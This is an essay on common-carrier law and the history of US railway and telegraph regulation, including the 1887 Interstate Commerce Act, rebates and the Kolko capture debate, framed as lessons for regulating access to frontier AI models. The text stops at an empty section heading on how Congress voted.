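# Lessons from Telegraph and Railway Regulation for Access to Frontier AI Models

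## What does a common carrier owe the public?

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for anyone and must by law do so on fair terms. Ferrymen and wagoners were early English examples. Railways and telegraph companies became the important carriers in the nineteenth century because whole regions depended on them. Governments in the United States, Britain and Canada wrote rules on whom these companies had to serve, what they could charge and, later, who could compete with them. Historians and economists still disagree about whether the rules restrained the companies or ended up protecting them.

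Artificial intelligence has revived the dispute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use one through a chat application. Businesses usually pay the developer for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can instead download its numerical parameters and run it. A withheld model is one that its developer uses internally or shares with selected parties but does not offer to the public. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as seeing "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". How far that comparison holds depends on what carriers owed the public and why.

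### The old duties

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. Under the usual rules the owner had no remedy in the royal courts, because there was no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force. The King's Bench still held the ferryman liable. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) places this case near the start of a long line in which courts held people liable for work they had undertaken and then done badly. The plaintiff usually had to prove a particular promise. But if the defendant offered his trade to the public, as a "common" surgeon, tailor or carrier, the judges treated that offer as a sufficient promise.

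The duty to serve covered fewer trades than the duty to take care. It required a business to accept every customer who asked for the service it offered and paid for it, unless there was a lawful reason to refuse. William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* summarised English law, grouped carriers with farriers and tailors when he discussed bad workmanship, but named only innkeepers and other victuallers when he discussed turning customers away. Carriers owed the duty to serve as well. A late seventeenth-century court held one liable for refusing goods and compared him to an innkeeper who refuses a guest. By the nineteenth century, only innkeepers and carriers still had to serve all comers and answer for customers' goods even when they had not been negligent.

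The judges' reasons concerned people far from home. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper had turned away a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. Judge Coleridge answered that travellers most needed an inn at such times, especially in the days when robbers worked the roads. Carriers were strictly liable because judges distrusted them. Chief Justice Holt reasoned in 1701 that a carrier who reported a robbery might have arranged it, and that the customer could never prove it. It is less clear why carriers should also have to accept everybody, and Ray finds that most of the cases simply assume this duty.

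The duty to serve had limits. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* (2023) lists the standard reasons a carrier could refuse service: the coach was full, the customer would not pay, or the person or parcel was a danger to others.

### Open to everyone, or the only wharf in the port?

Lawyers have offered two rival grounds for singling out these businesses. One is that the business holds itself out to serve everyone. An innkeeper who hangs out a sign invites travellers to count on a bed, so he should not be free to turn them away on a whim. But a grocer hangs out a sign too, and as Nachbar stresses in *The Public Network* (2008), American law leaves grocers and doctors largely free to pick their customers, even though food and medical care matter more to most people than carriage does. Contract law does not support this ground either, because an enforceable promise needs something given in return, and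 a person who has just walked through the door has given nothing.

The other ground is monopoly. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would agree to, but a public wharf that was the only one in its port had to keep its charges "reasonable and moderate". Such a wharf was "affected with a public interest". In 1810 English judges applied the idea to the London Dock Company, the only company that could store certain imported wines before the importer had paid duty on them. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to fourteen privately owned grain elevators that stood between the railway tracks and the harbour in Chicago, and upheld Illinois's cap on their charges.

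Ricks and Sitaraman still build on this second ground in *What Centuries of Common Law Can Teach Us About Regulating Social Media*, arguing that essential services that tend towards monopoly or oligopoly need special rules. This argument fits the history badly. Inns owed the same duties whether or not they had rivals nearby, and Nachbar points out that taxis and lorries came under nondiscrimination rules in markets with many competitors.

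Ray bases a common carrier's duties on government grants instead of market power. A grant may let a company take private land under eminent domain (the state's power to force a sale for public use), run wires along public roads or hold a legal monopoly, or it may be public money. In return for any of these, Ray argues, the company owes service to everyone at reasonable rates. On this account, railways owed their duties both because they took charge of other people's goods and because they held grants. Telegraph companies owed theirs only because they held grants, since a message, as the Supreme Court held in 1894, is not something the company could embezzle.

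This account may be too neat. In the 1810 wine case, Lord Ellenborough wrote that a "virtual monopoly" was enough to create the duty, and Hale's port might have had only one wharf because the port was new. Ray replies that the wine monopoly came from a statute and that Hale had in mind wharves on the Crown's property. Nachbar objects on different grounds that most trades in America before the Civil War needed a licence, yet few had to serve everyone. If accepting a permission were enough to create the duty, a state could forbid almost anything and then attach the duty to the permission. Reid (2024) goes further and calls the law of common carriage incoherent.

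None of these theories covers all the cases. This hardly mattered for railways, because most of them satisfied every test. It matters more for a business that sells to all comers but has taken no land and faces several rivals. Even for such a business, the argument is now mostly about policy. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court stopped limiting price regulation to businesses it classed as public, so an American legislature no longer has to prove that a company is a carrier to control its rates.

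### Six rules and what each leaves open

Common carriage has separate parts, though people often speak of it as a single thing. The parts are easier to see in the example of a town with one railway and two flour mills.

The duty to serve requires a railway to carry flour for two competing mills, but it does not determine what the railway may charge each one. In 1892 the Supreme Court said the common law had "demanded little more" of carriers than to take everyone's goods in turn at a reasonable charge, though a New Jersey court had held in 1874 that railways must show "perfect impartiality". The duty also does not usually require a railway to lay track to the next town. Water and gas companies often had to extend their mains as a city grew, which Nachbar treats as a further obligation.

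A nondiscrimination rule requires a carrier to give similarly situated customers the same price, access and quality. A railway would have to charge two similarly situated mills the same rate, but that rate may be high. Sitaraman said in an interview with PBS that under such a rule for AI, users would still pay, but the seller could not charge one business more than another. The main difficulty is deciding which customers are similarly situated. If one mill fills a train every day and another fills half a wagon a week, it is not obvious that they should pay the same rate per ton.

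The duty to charge reasonable rates concerns the level of the price. At common law, a shipper who thought a charge excessive could sue afterward, but suing is slow and costs more than most overcharges. Under rate regulation, a public body sets a maximum or a minimum rate in advance. A maximum protects shippers from being overcharged by the railway, while a minimum protects the railway from competitors who would carry the same goods for less.

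A published tariff is a public list of prices and terms that the company must follow. A small mill can use it to check whether it is paying more than its neighbour. Rival railways can read it too, which makes it easier for companies that want to keep prices up to monitor each other.

Entry control means nobody may start or extend a service without official permission. It can save a town from the waste of two half-empty lines, but it can also keep out a second line that would have lowered rates for the town's mills. Regulators often paired it with a ban on closing lines without permission. Sitaraman treats this ban as separate from the duty to serve because it is part of dividing up routes.

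Structural separation is a ban on owning both a network and the businesses that compete for its use. A railway, for example, may not own one of the mills it serves. The ban targets the motive for favouritism, so regulators have less need to inspect every price. In *Munn*, the U.S. Supreme Court took a similar ban for granted when it accepted a brief stating that "public policy forbids" a carrier to run grain elevators. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) distinguish structural separation from nondiscrimination and rate regulation in their proposals for AI.

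### Why a railway charges unequal prices

Suppose a railway line costs $900,000 a year to build and maintain, however much it carries, and each extra ton costs another $1 in fuel and handling. At 100,000 tons, the total is $1 million, or an average of $10 a ton. But if freight would otherwise go another way, carrying it at any rate above $1 a ton adds to profit.

Suppose 40,000 of those tons belong to shippers beside a river, where a barge will take them for slightly more than $4 a ton. If the railway charges everyone $10, the river shippers will switch to barges. The remaining 60,000 tons must then cover the whole $900,000 cost of the track, and the average cost rises to $16 a ton. If the railway charges the river shippers $4 instead, it still gets $3 a ton from them towards the track, or $120,000 in all, and can break even by charging the inland shippers $14.

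| Pricing | River shippers pay | Inland shippers must pay for the line to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, river trade stays | $10 | $10 |
| One rate, river trade leaves | – | $16 |
| Two rates | $4 | $14 |

Inland shippers pay $14 a ton, three and a half times the river rate for the same haul, but they would pay $16 if the railway had kept to one price and lost the river trade. That is the best defence of unequal rates. Its weakness is that nothing stops the railway from charging more than $14. A miller with no access to a barge or a second railway will pay any rate that still makes shipping flour worthwhile.

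The problem is worse when two railways connect the same cities. Each gains by undercutting the other as long as the rate stays above $1, but a line that ends up charging $1 recovers none of its $900,000. The owners cannot move the track elsewhere. Railways therefore cut rates where lines competed and raised them where a town had only one line, so a short trip could cost more than a longer one over the same rails. A large shipper who could threaten to switch lines might also get a rebate, a secret refund that brought the price below the published rate. Railways had reason to hide these refunds, because an open rate cut would have led every other shipper to ask for the same.

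### The main dates

American law took up these practices piece by piece, and loosened its hold a century later.

- 1877: In *Munn v. Illinois* the Supreme Court lets a state cap the charges of grain elevators.
- 1887: The Interstate Commerce Act sets rules for railway rates and creates the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).
- 1903: The Elkins Act punishes shippers who take rebates as well as railways that give them.
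- 1906: The Hepburn Act lets the ICC set maximum railway rates.
- 1910: The Mann-Elkins Act lets the ICC suspend rate increases and adds telegraph and telephone companies.
- 1920: The Transportation Act adds minimum rates and entry control for railways.
- 1934: The Communications Act moves telegraphs and telephones to a new Federal Communications Commission.
- 1980: The Staggers Act lifts most control of railway rates.
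- 1995: Congress votes to abolish the ICC.

### Capture and entrenchment

Critics of this legislation make two charges that are easy to confuse, regulatory capture and entrenchment. In regulatory capture, a regulator or the law itself is steered towards the interests of the regulated companies. Entrenchment protects established companies from rivals, whether or not anyone intended it.

A company can capture its regulator without becoming entrenched. Suppose a railway persuades its regulator to approve a rate of $14 a ton when $10 would cover its costs. Shippers lose, but if anyone may still build a competing line, the high rate encourages competitors to enter. The expense of laying track, which the regulator did not create, may still deter investors.

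Conversely, a regulation can protect a dominant company without any lobbying or capture. Suppose a legislature passes a safety law over the loud objections of the biggest railway, and compliance costs every railway $500,000 a year regardless of size. A railway that carries a million tons a year pays 50 cents a ton. A newcomer with 50,000 tons would pay $10 a ton, so it probably never opens, which leaves the biggest railway safer from competition than before.

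Sitaraman observes that some people describe all of public-utility law as antimonopoly, while others call it capture because businesses can benefit from regulation. A benefit alone does not prove either description. A ban on rebates, for example, saves a railway money and also helps the small shipper who never got one. To show capture, a historian needs evidence of influence, such as who drafted the bill, who sat on the commission, and what the companies asked for and got. A railway president's letter in favour of a bill is evidence of influence, but it cannot show that rivals then stayed away. To show that, a historian has to count the new lines and follow prices after the law took effect.

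## Did the law curb the railways' power?

By the 1870s Americans were complaining about unequal rates, secret rebates, and the goodwill that railways bought from officials. Between 1887 and 1910 Congress passed a series of Acts against these practices. The Acts changed how railways treated different customers more than they changed the general level of rates. Their effect on the railways' political influence is the hardest to measure.

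### Rebates, short hauls and free passes

The most notorious rebates were for oil. On 18 January 1872 the Pennsylvania Railroad signed a contract with the South Improvement Company, whose shareholders included John D. Rockefeller, head of the refining firm Standard Oil. The New York Central and the Erie, which also carried oil to the Atlantic, signed soon afterwards, according to Ida Tarbell's *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904). The contract set a rate for every barrel and required the railroad to give part of it back to the company. The full text is in the House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* (1888).

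| One barrel | Other shippers pay | South Improvement pays | South Improvement collects on each barrel shipped by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, oil fields to Cleveland | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Crude, oil fields to New York | $2.56 | $1.50 | $1.06 |
| Refined, Cleveland to New York | $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Refined, oil fields to New York | $2.92 | $1.60 | $1.32 |

The last column shows the drawback, a payment to one shipper out of the freight charges paid by another. An independent refiner in Cleveland that brought in a barrel of crude and sent a barrel of refined oil to New York would have paid $2.80 for the two journeys, and 90 cents of that would have gone to its competitor. The competitor would have paid $1.90 for the same two journeys.

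The railways also promised to send the company a copy of every waybill each day, so it would have known what its rivals shipped, to whom and at what price. They agreed to raise or lower their rates, as far as the law allowed, to protect the company against "loss or injury by competition". In return the company would divide the eastbound oil among them, 45 per cent to the Pennsylvania and 27.5 per cent to each of the others, which would have ended their rate wars over oil. One clause allowed the same rebates to anyone else who could supply as much traffic and had equal works, but a small refiner could never have met that condition.

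The contract never took effect. Tarbell recounts that rumours of the new rates reached the oil fields in February 1872, and that the railways cancelled the contract after the producers mounted a blockade. Standard Oil nonetheless bought nearly all of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. It later argued that a contract that never took effect could not have driven anyone to sell, and that it had made some of the purchases before the signing. Crane (2012) replies in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871 and that rumour was enough to frighten the independents. On 25 March 1872 the railways promised the producers equal rates, but Tarbell quotes a railway official who admitted that his line and another kept paying a 24-cent drawback on the agreed rate of $1.35.

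Standard Oil's defenders say it earned its discounts. It promised one railway sixty carloads a day, enough to run whole trains of oil cars. The railway's executives said this would cut the round trip between Cleveland and New York from thirty days to ten, and the required investment from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard Oil also loaded its own cars and accepted the risk of fire. Crane accepts that these savings could justify part of the rebates, but finds no evidence that anyone set the rebates in proportion to them. The drawbacks are even harder to justify this way, because Standard Oil did not make its rivals' oil cheaper to carry by loading its own.

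Towns had a similar grievance. Carriage makers in Cincinnati paid the same rate to ship goods to Atlanta, 474 miles away, as to Augusta, 645 miles away. They paid 30 cents more per hundred pounds to ship to Social Circle, a small Georgia town between the two, according to the court record on Justia. Atlanta and Augusta had other ways to get their goods.

Officials often travelled free. Parsons (1906), in *The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, describes annual passes for legislators, judges, mayors and tax assessors in every state. Some railways expected something in return. One refused an Illinois legislator a pass, reminding him that he had voted against its interests after accepting an earlier one. A former county auditor said that one company's taxes rose by about $20,000 a year because it was stingy with passes. Parsons was a campaigner and left many of his informants unnamed, so his stories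 cannot show how often a pass changed a vote.

### The six clauses of 1887

*Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (Buck, 2025) quotes an 1886 Senate report that gave Congress the broad task of addressing the "steady growth and extending influence of corporate power". The law that followed in February 1887, *An act to regulate commerce*, was narrower. It applied to railways, and only to traffic that crossed a state or national border. Its main rules dealt with prices and service.

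Section 1 said that all charges must be "reasonable and just". It did not say how to work out a reasonable charge.

Section 2 banned railways from charging one person more or less than another for the same kind of service at the same time "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The ban covered special rates, rebates, drawbacks and any other device for charging different prices, so it would have applied to the South Improvement contract.

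Section 3 prohibited any "undue or unreasonable preference" for a person, a firm, a place or a type of traffic. It also required railways to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but it did not require a railway to share its tracks or stations with a competitor.

Section 4, the short-haul clause, barred a railway from charging more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction. Congress again limited the rule to "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". It also let the new Interstate Commerce Commission grant exceptions.

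Section 5 banned pooling, in which competing railways divide their traffic or earnings by agreed shares. Each day a pool continued counted as a separate offence.

Section 6 required railways to publish their tariffs and keep them at each station, in large type, for the public to inspect. A railway had to give ten days' notice of an increase but could cut a rate at once. By the time of the 1897 court cases, it also had to give three days' notice of a reduction.

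The last two clauses had opposite effects on the railways' ability to keep rates up. The ban on pools ended the agreements by which they had shared out traffic for that purpose. Published tariffs made it easier to keep rates up, because each railway could read its rivals' rates and the notice periods gave it time to respond.

Enforcement was weak. The five commissioners could not own railway shares, and no more than three could belong to one party. They could demand a company's books, investigate without waiting for a complaint and order a railway to stop violating the Act. But if the railway ignored the order, somebody had to take the railway to a federal court, which could rehear the facts. A wilful breach of the Act carried a fine of up to $5,000. Crane notes that the law did not generally make shippers liable for accepting a rebate until 1903.

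### The Supreme Court narrows the Act

In May 1894 the Commission ruled that rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to eight southern cities were unreasonable. It ordered more than twenty railways and steamship lines not to exceed a list of maximum rates. The maximum for shipping first-class goods from Cincinnati to Atlanta, for example, was 86 cents per hundred pounds. The companies did not comply, and the dispute became the Maximum Freight Rate case, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* (1897).

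Justice Brewer, writing for the Supreme Court, distinguished deciding whether a railway had charged too much, which was a judge's job, from setting what it must charge in future, which was a legislator's. Congress could give the Commission the power to set future rates, but so large a power had to be granted in plain words. Brewer quoted the laws of eleven states, including Georgia and Illinois, that had granted it this way, and found no similar wording in the federal Act. The Commission's lawyer, George Edmunds, had warned that an order merely to be reasonable would amount to "a moral lecture". If the Commission condemned a rate of $1, for example, the railway could try 98 cents, and the shippers would have to begin again.

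The law suffered a second setback in November 1897, this time to its short-haul clause. Merchants in Troy, Alabama, had complained in 1892 that they paid more than merchants in Montgomery, 52 miles further along the same line. Sending cotton to the Atlantic ports cost 47 cents per hundred pounds from Troy and 40 cents from Montgomery, although Montgomery's cotton passed through Troy on the way. The Commission sided with Troy on most points in 1893. The railways ignored the decision and won in every court, finally in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*.

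The Court held that competition could make the "circumstances and conditions" of two towns dissimilar. Montgomery had more railways and stood on a river that was open all year. When rail rates there were higher, boats took some of the trade, and the railways cut their rates to match. This defence of unequal rates, the same as in the earlier example of the river and inland shippers, has some force. But the competition at Montgomery was less free than it looked. The appeals court, which had also ruled for the railways, noted with approval that a traffic association of the carriers "controlled and regulated" that competition through a common schedule of rates.

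Railways faced competition at most large cities, so the exception threatened to leave the rule with little effect. A later decision, available on Justia, confirmed that competition from another railway subject to the Act also counted. Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the Court had gone far towards making the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes". He may have overstated the damage, because the Court left the ban on rebates intact. A railway still had to charge two shippers the same price for sending the same goods over the same line, and it could not justify a rebate by citing competition from another route.

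Over these years the railways won fifteen of sixteen Supreme Court cases about the Commission's rate rulings, according to *The Interstate Commerce Act*, a short history of the law. The history adds that the Commission itself was lenient at first and approved many exceptions to the short-haul clause. After 1897 the commissioners told Congress that the public should stop looking to them for "a protection which it is powerless to extend".

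### Congress restores the Commission's powers

Congress tackled rebates first. The Elkins Act of 1903, which many railways supported, made railway companies, not just the employees who arranged the deals, liable for departing from their published tariffs. Shippers who asked for or accepted a rebate now faced the same fines as the railway, from $1,000 to $20,000 for each offence.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 reversed the Maximum Freight Rate decision. The new section 15, reprinted in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, let the Commission set a maximum rate once it had found the existing one unlawful. The Commission's orders took effect after at least thirty days. Before the act, a railway could ignore the Commission and wait for a lawsuit, but now it had to ask a court to suspend an order or risk a penalty of $5,000 a day for disobeying it.

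The same Act contained the commodities clause, a form of structural separation. From May 1908 a railway could not carry goods across state lines if it had produced them or owned them, except for timber and supplies for its own use. Congress was mainly concerned with the Pennsylvania railways that owned coal mines. If such a railway raised its rate on coal by $1 a ton, the extra dollar its own mine paid would go back to the mine's owner, while an independent mine would lose the dollar. Published tariffs and equal rates do not remove this advantage, since both mines already pay the same rate.

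In 1909 the Supreme Court weakened the clause by holding that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, because the coal belonged to the mining company. Two years later it stopped one railway from running such a company as its own department. The rule therefore made railways change how they held their mines, but it did not reliably remove their reason to favour those mines.

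Congress also restricted free passes in 1906. The 1887 Act had let railways carry their own staff free and exchange passes with other companies for their officers and employees, but it did not separately ban passes for politicians. The Hepburn Act prohibited free interstate travel except for listed groups such as railway employees, ministers of religion and people doing charitable work. Anyone else who used a pass faced the same fine as the railway, $100 to $2,000.

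In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act restored the force of the short-haul clause and brought telegraph companies under the Commission's authority. Congress removed the words about similar circumstances and conditions, on which the railways had won the Alabama Midland case. A railway now needed the Commission's approval to charge more for a shorter trip. The Act also let the Commission suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, and required the railway to prove that the increase was reasonable. In 1911 the Commission used this power and refused general increases to the eastern and western railways. *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Harbeson, 1967) lists the series of rate cases that began with these refusals.

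### What happened to rates

Most measurements of the law's effect cover the first few years after 1887, when the Commission still interpreted the short-haul clause strictly. Historians broadly agree that short-haul rates fell, but they disagree about long-haul rates between big cities, where several railways competed and repeatedly tried to fix prices together. The largest of these cartels, the Joint Executive Committee, covered freight between Chicago and the Atlantic.

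*The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) gives the most useful overview of this dispute. Porter (1983) and Ulen (1983) found that long-haul rates swung widely and often. MacAvoy (1965) held that the law then helped the railways keep their agreements, and scholars who share this view point to the higher and steadier long-haul rates after 1887. Ulen was not convinced that the law caused this change, because strong and steady demand could have made a private agreement easier to keep. Zerbe (1980) questioned the statistics behind the claim.

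Gilligan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require a stronger cartel. A railway might carry 10,000 tons to a big city at $4 a ton and 10,000 tons to a small town on the way at $6. If it cuts the city rate by 50 cents to win business, it loses $5,000 on the city freight it already has. Suppose the railway charges $5 for both places after the short-haul clause takes effect. The same 50-cent cut then costs it $10,000, because the town's rate must fall too. Town shippers pay less than before, city shippers pay more, and rate wars over city freight become less common. The railway may gain or lose overall. In the general version of the model, city rates rise only if each railway expects its own decisions to affect the price there.

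Because the economists could not tell from the theory who gained, they turned to share prices. They took monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 and removed the part that followed the stock market, bank clearings, iron output and the general price level. They then looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, when the Supreme Court struck down state control of interstate rates and so made a federal law likely, and in April and May 1887, when the Commission began work.

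| Group of companies | Unusual gain over the two periods |
|---|---|
| Coal-mining companies | 15.8% |
| Southern railways | 13.1% |
| Railways between Chicago and the Atlantic | 11.0% |
| Western railways | 4.6% |
| Railways with mostly short-haul traffic | 4.1% |
| Iowa railways | 2.3% |

The coal companies represent shippers who depended on a single line. Investors seem to have expected both the coal companies and the railways to gain, which does not fit well with the idea that one side simply beat the other. A rough calculation puts the railways' gain at $461.3 million. Railways that earned high returns, a sign of captive local traffic, gained more. Belonging to an unstable cartel made no clear difference to a railway's gain, which counts against MacAvoy's view.

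These results are suggestive but thin. Only the three largest gains in the table were clearly different from zero, and the comparison between kinds of railway rests on five groups. The result for the first period is ambiguous, because investors may have welcomed the end of state rate laws more than the prospect of a federal one. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected in 1887, ten years before the Supreme Court gutted the short-haul clause.

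Wheat prices provide separate evidence, because the gap between the prices in two cities is a rough guide to the cost of moving wheat between them. *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2013) compares these gaps between American cities before and after the Act, with European cities as a control group. The Act had no effect on the average cost of transport, but the cost became much less volatile. Blonigen and Cristea conclude that the law helped to stabilise the cartels' prices after a period of price wars.

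Rates probably did become steadier, but the cause is uncertain. Published tariffs would steady rates by helping railways monitor one another's prices, and the short-haul clause would do so by making rate cuts more expensive. The ban on pooling should have made rates less steady. Comparing wheat prices before and after 1887 cannot separate the effects of these rules, because they all began that year. The comparison also provides little evidence about places like Troy or Social Circle.

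Falling costs are the main rival explanation for lower railway rates. Railways grew more productive throughout this period, and the gaps between crop prices in different states kept narrowing until the First World War. A gradual fall in costs can account for most of the long decline in average rates, and the wheat study gives no reason to credit the Act with that decline. But cheaper fuel or bigger trains would lower the cost of long and short trips alike, so they do not explain why a railway would narrow the gap in rates between a captive town and a competitive city just after Congress told it to. Mergers do not explain this either, since the great wave of railway mergers came more than a decade later.

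By about 1910 costs were rising, and regulation began to affect the level of rates as well. In 1911 the Commission refused rate increases, which held rates below what the railways wanted to charge. It could do this because of the Hepburn and Mann-Elkins Acts, since the 1887 law had not given it the power to block increases.

### Who still got special treatment

Small towns made their clearest gains between 1887 and 1897, then had much less protection until Congress rewrote the short-haul clause in 1910. The clause explains this timing better than falling costs do, because the railways fought it in court for years and kept their higher short-haul charges after they won.

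Secret rebates lasted longer. Parsons wrote in 1906 that discrimination was still a leading characteristic of the railway system. He devoted chapters to rebates for a Colorado fuel company, fees paid to grain elevator owners, and "midnight tariffs". With a midnight tariff, a railway tipped off a favoured customer and then briefly published a low rate, so the customer had his goods ready before anyone else noticed. This gave him what was effectively a rebate while obeying the rule on published prices.

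The evidence for the Elkins Act is better. Harbeson reports that the railways' earnings and average revenue per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile) rose once the secret concessions ended, while no one has shown that published rates rose significantly. If that is right, the extra money came largely from customers who had been paying less than the published price. The Act narrowed the price gap between large and small shippers by making the large ones pay more. This helped small refiners compete but did not make their own freight cheaper.

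Mergers are a stronger rival explanation for the decline in rebates. Around 1900 the big eastern railways bought blocks of one another's shares, partly because the Supreme Court had just outlawed their rate-fixing associations. A large shipper has less leverage in threatening to switch lines if the same people control both. Some of the decline would therefore have happened without the Elkins Act. No study described here separates the two causes. Parsons still found many devices for favouring particular shippers in 1906, which suggests that common ownership had not ended the practice.

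### Influence over officials

Nobody has measured the railways' political influence as economists have measured their rates. The states' experience with passes gives some reason to doubt that the federal ban weakened that influence. Pennsylvania's constitution already prohibited passes for anyone except railway staff, yet Parsons had photographs of passes that the Pennsylvania Railroad gave to state legislators between 1903 and 1905. Joseph Folk, the governor of Missouri, told him that a badly enforced ban could make matters worse, because a legislator who accepted a pass had broken the law and the railway could threaten to expose him.

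The railway had begun to cut back on free passes before Congress acted. Its managers complained that free riders were crowding out paying passengers, and it announced that from January 1906 only employees would travel free. It did refuse many Pittsburgh politicians, but that same month it sent a pass to every member of the legislature in Ohio, where Parsons thought it still needed political support. So even if passes became rarer after the Hepburn Act, the law was not the only reason.

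A pass was only one way to win over an official. None of the Acts from 1887 to 1910 stopped a legislator from owning railway shares or working as a railway's lawyer. In 1907, Congress dealt with company donations to federal election campaigns in a separate law that applied to every corporation.

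## Who wanted railway regulation?

Many railway managers asked Congress to regulate their industry. The historian Gabriel Kolko drew on this in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) to argue that the railways were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation". Most historians until then had seen the federal laws as a victory of farmers and other shippers over the railways. Kolko conceded that the railways had not started the campaign and that no bill could have passed without shippers' support, as Harbeson notes in a review of the book, but he argued that the railways steered the result.

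### Kolko's case

Kolko starts with the failure of the railway pools. Each member could gain by secretly offering a rebate to a large shipper while the others kept to the agreement. Most courts refused to enforce these agreements because they thought price-fixing was against the public interest. A railway that caught another cheating could do little except cut its own rates, and the pool then collapsed, whereas a federal law could punish the railway that cheated.

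Kolko found that railway men said much the same. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist who admired the book, retells its evidence in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*. In 1876 Albert Fink, the best-known organiser of pools, doubted that voluntary cooperation would work and wrote that "governmental supervision and authority may be required to some extent". A director of the Pennsylvania Railroad proposed in 1877 that the government fix rates and prosecute anyone who departed from them. Joseph Nimmo, a government statistician, reported in 1879 that managers generally favoured a confederation of railways under government control. John Green, a vice president of the Pennsylvania, told a House committee in 1884 that most railways would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them 6 per cent dividends. Dozens of railway men testified at Senate committee hearings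 in 1885, and all but one strongly supported federal regulation in principle.

The first appointments to the Interstate Commerce Commission also fit Kolko's account. Its chairman, Thomas Cooley, had worked as an arbitrator for Fink's pool. Another commissioner, Aldace Walker, left after two years to head an association of western railways. Twenty-two lines had formed the association in 1889, with the Commission's encouragement, to keep rates up, and said its purpose was to enforce the new law. Rate wars wrecked it by the spring of that year. According to Kolko, this failure is why the railways went back to Congress for a stronger law.

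His best evidence is the Elkins Act of 1903. Alexander Cassatt, the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, wanted to stop paying rebates to Carnegie Steel, but Andrew Carnegie threatened to build a competing line. Cassatt had his general counsel, James Logan, draft a bill against rebates in 1901, and Logan told reporters that it would free the railways from "the dictation of the great shippers". Senator Stephen Elkins, who introduced the bill, was part-owner of a railway. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act*, the larger railways widely supported the bill, which passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 250 votes to 6.

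### Other people who wanted a law

The campaign for the 1887 Act began with oil producers. In 1876 independent producers in western Pennsylvania persuaded their congressman, James Hopkins, to introduce a bill against rebates, because the railways were giving rebates to Standard Oil. The bill died in committee. The producers drafted another, and nearly 15,000 people signed petitions for it. The historian Gerald Nash gave this account in 1957. In 1955 Lee Benson had argued that New York merchants played the leading role. They complained that railway rates favoured rival ports such as Baltimore.

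Edward Purcell, writing in 1967, doubted that any one group led the push for regulation. He found that businessmen were divided by region and trade, and that many wanted federal protection from a national economy that threatened them. They were still divided in 1890, when the boards of trade in Detroit and Indianapolis wanted Congress to repeal the Interstate Commerce Act because they thought it had raised rates. After 1903 some shippers asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission set rates, while others, including the National Association of Manufacturers, opposed the idea.

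Kolko knew that shippers were divided, and argued that the railways could always find some group of shippers to speak for them. This makes his thesis hard to refute, since any shipper who supported a bill could be counted as a spokesman for the railways. A more useful test is which side won on the questions where railways and shippers disagreed.

Harbeson defended the older view that the laws served a public interest. He accepted one of Kolko's points, that when a few firms dominate an industry, they can follow one another's prices more easily once secret discounts stop. But he argued that this made it more important to control the published rates, which the Hepburn Act of 1906 soon gave the Commission power to do. On this view, the Elkins Act could help the railways earn more while also serving the public.

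### Checking the quotations

Two free-market writers, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, later checked Kolko's sources and found that some did not support him (*Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, 2015).

Kolko wrote that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently drafted the 1876 oil producers' bill. He cited Nash, who had relied on an anonymous newspaper column from Chicago, published four years later. The column also reported that the railway's representative, a Mr "Gowan", had supported the principles of a similar bill in Congress. This was Franklin Gowen, the railway's president, but a Philadelphia paper reported that he had given the bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had".

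Kolko also quoted Fink as telling a House committee in 1882 that "the first step" should be to legalise pooling, but left out the words "to that end". Fink was describing what the government might do if voluntary efforts failed. On the next page of his testimony, he said it would be better "not to interfere at the present stage, and perhaps not at any time".

Charles Francis Adams, later president of the Union Pacific, wrote to a congressman that everything depended on the men who sat on a commission, and that the right men could make any bill "produce the desired results". Kolko saw this as a cynical plan to control the regulator. Bradley and Donway point out that Adams told the Senate in 1885 that he wanted a commission that could only investigate and report. He accepted stronger measures after senators rejected this, and he had earlier explained that a moderate commission might head off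 "a demand for extreme legislation". On this reading, the railway men were bargaining under threat. Bradley and Donway's *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013) adds that managers could hardly have claimed to run ordinary private businesses, since they held state charters and already owed a carrier's duties.

These corrections damage Kolko's argument but do not refute it. Bradley and Donway had to withdraw one charge, that he had altered a quotation from the railway builder James J. Hill. They also regard enforceable pools as compatible with a free market. Burt (2015), in *The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko*, agrees and stresses that Fink wanted courts to enforce only the agreements that railways made voluntarily. But shippers would have paid the higher rate whether or not such pools were compatible with a free market. Fink also went beyond voluntary agreements at least once, in 1879,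 when he gave the Senate draft clauses under which all competing railways "shall jointly establish a tariff", which would become law once federal experts approved it.

### How Congress voted

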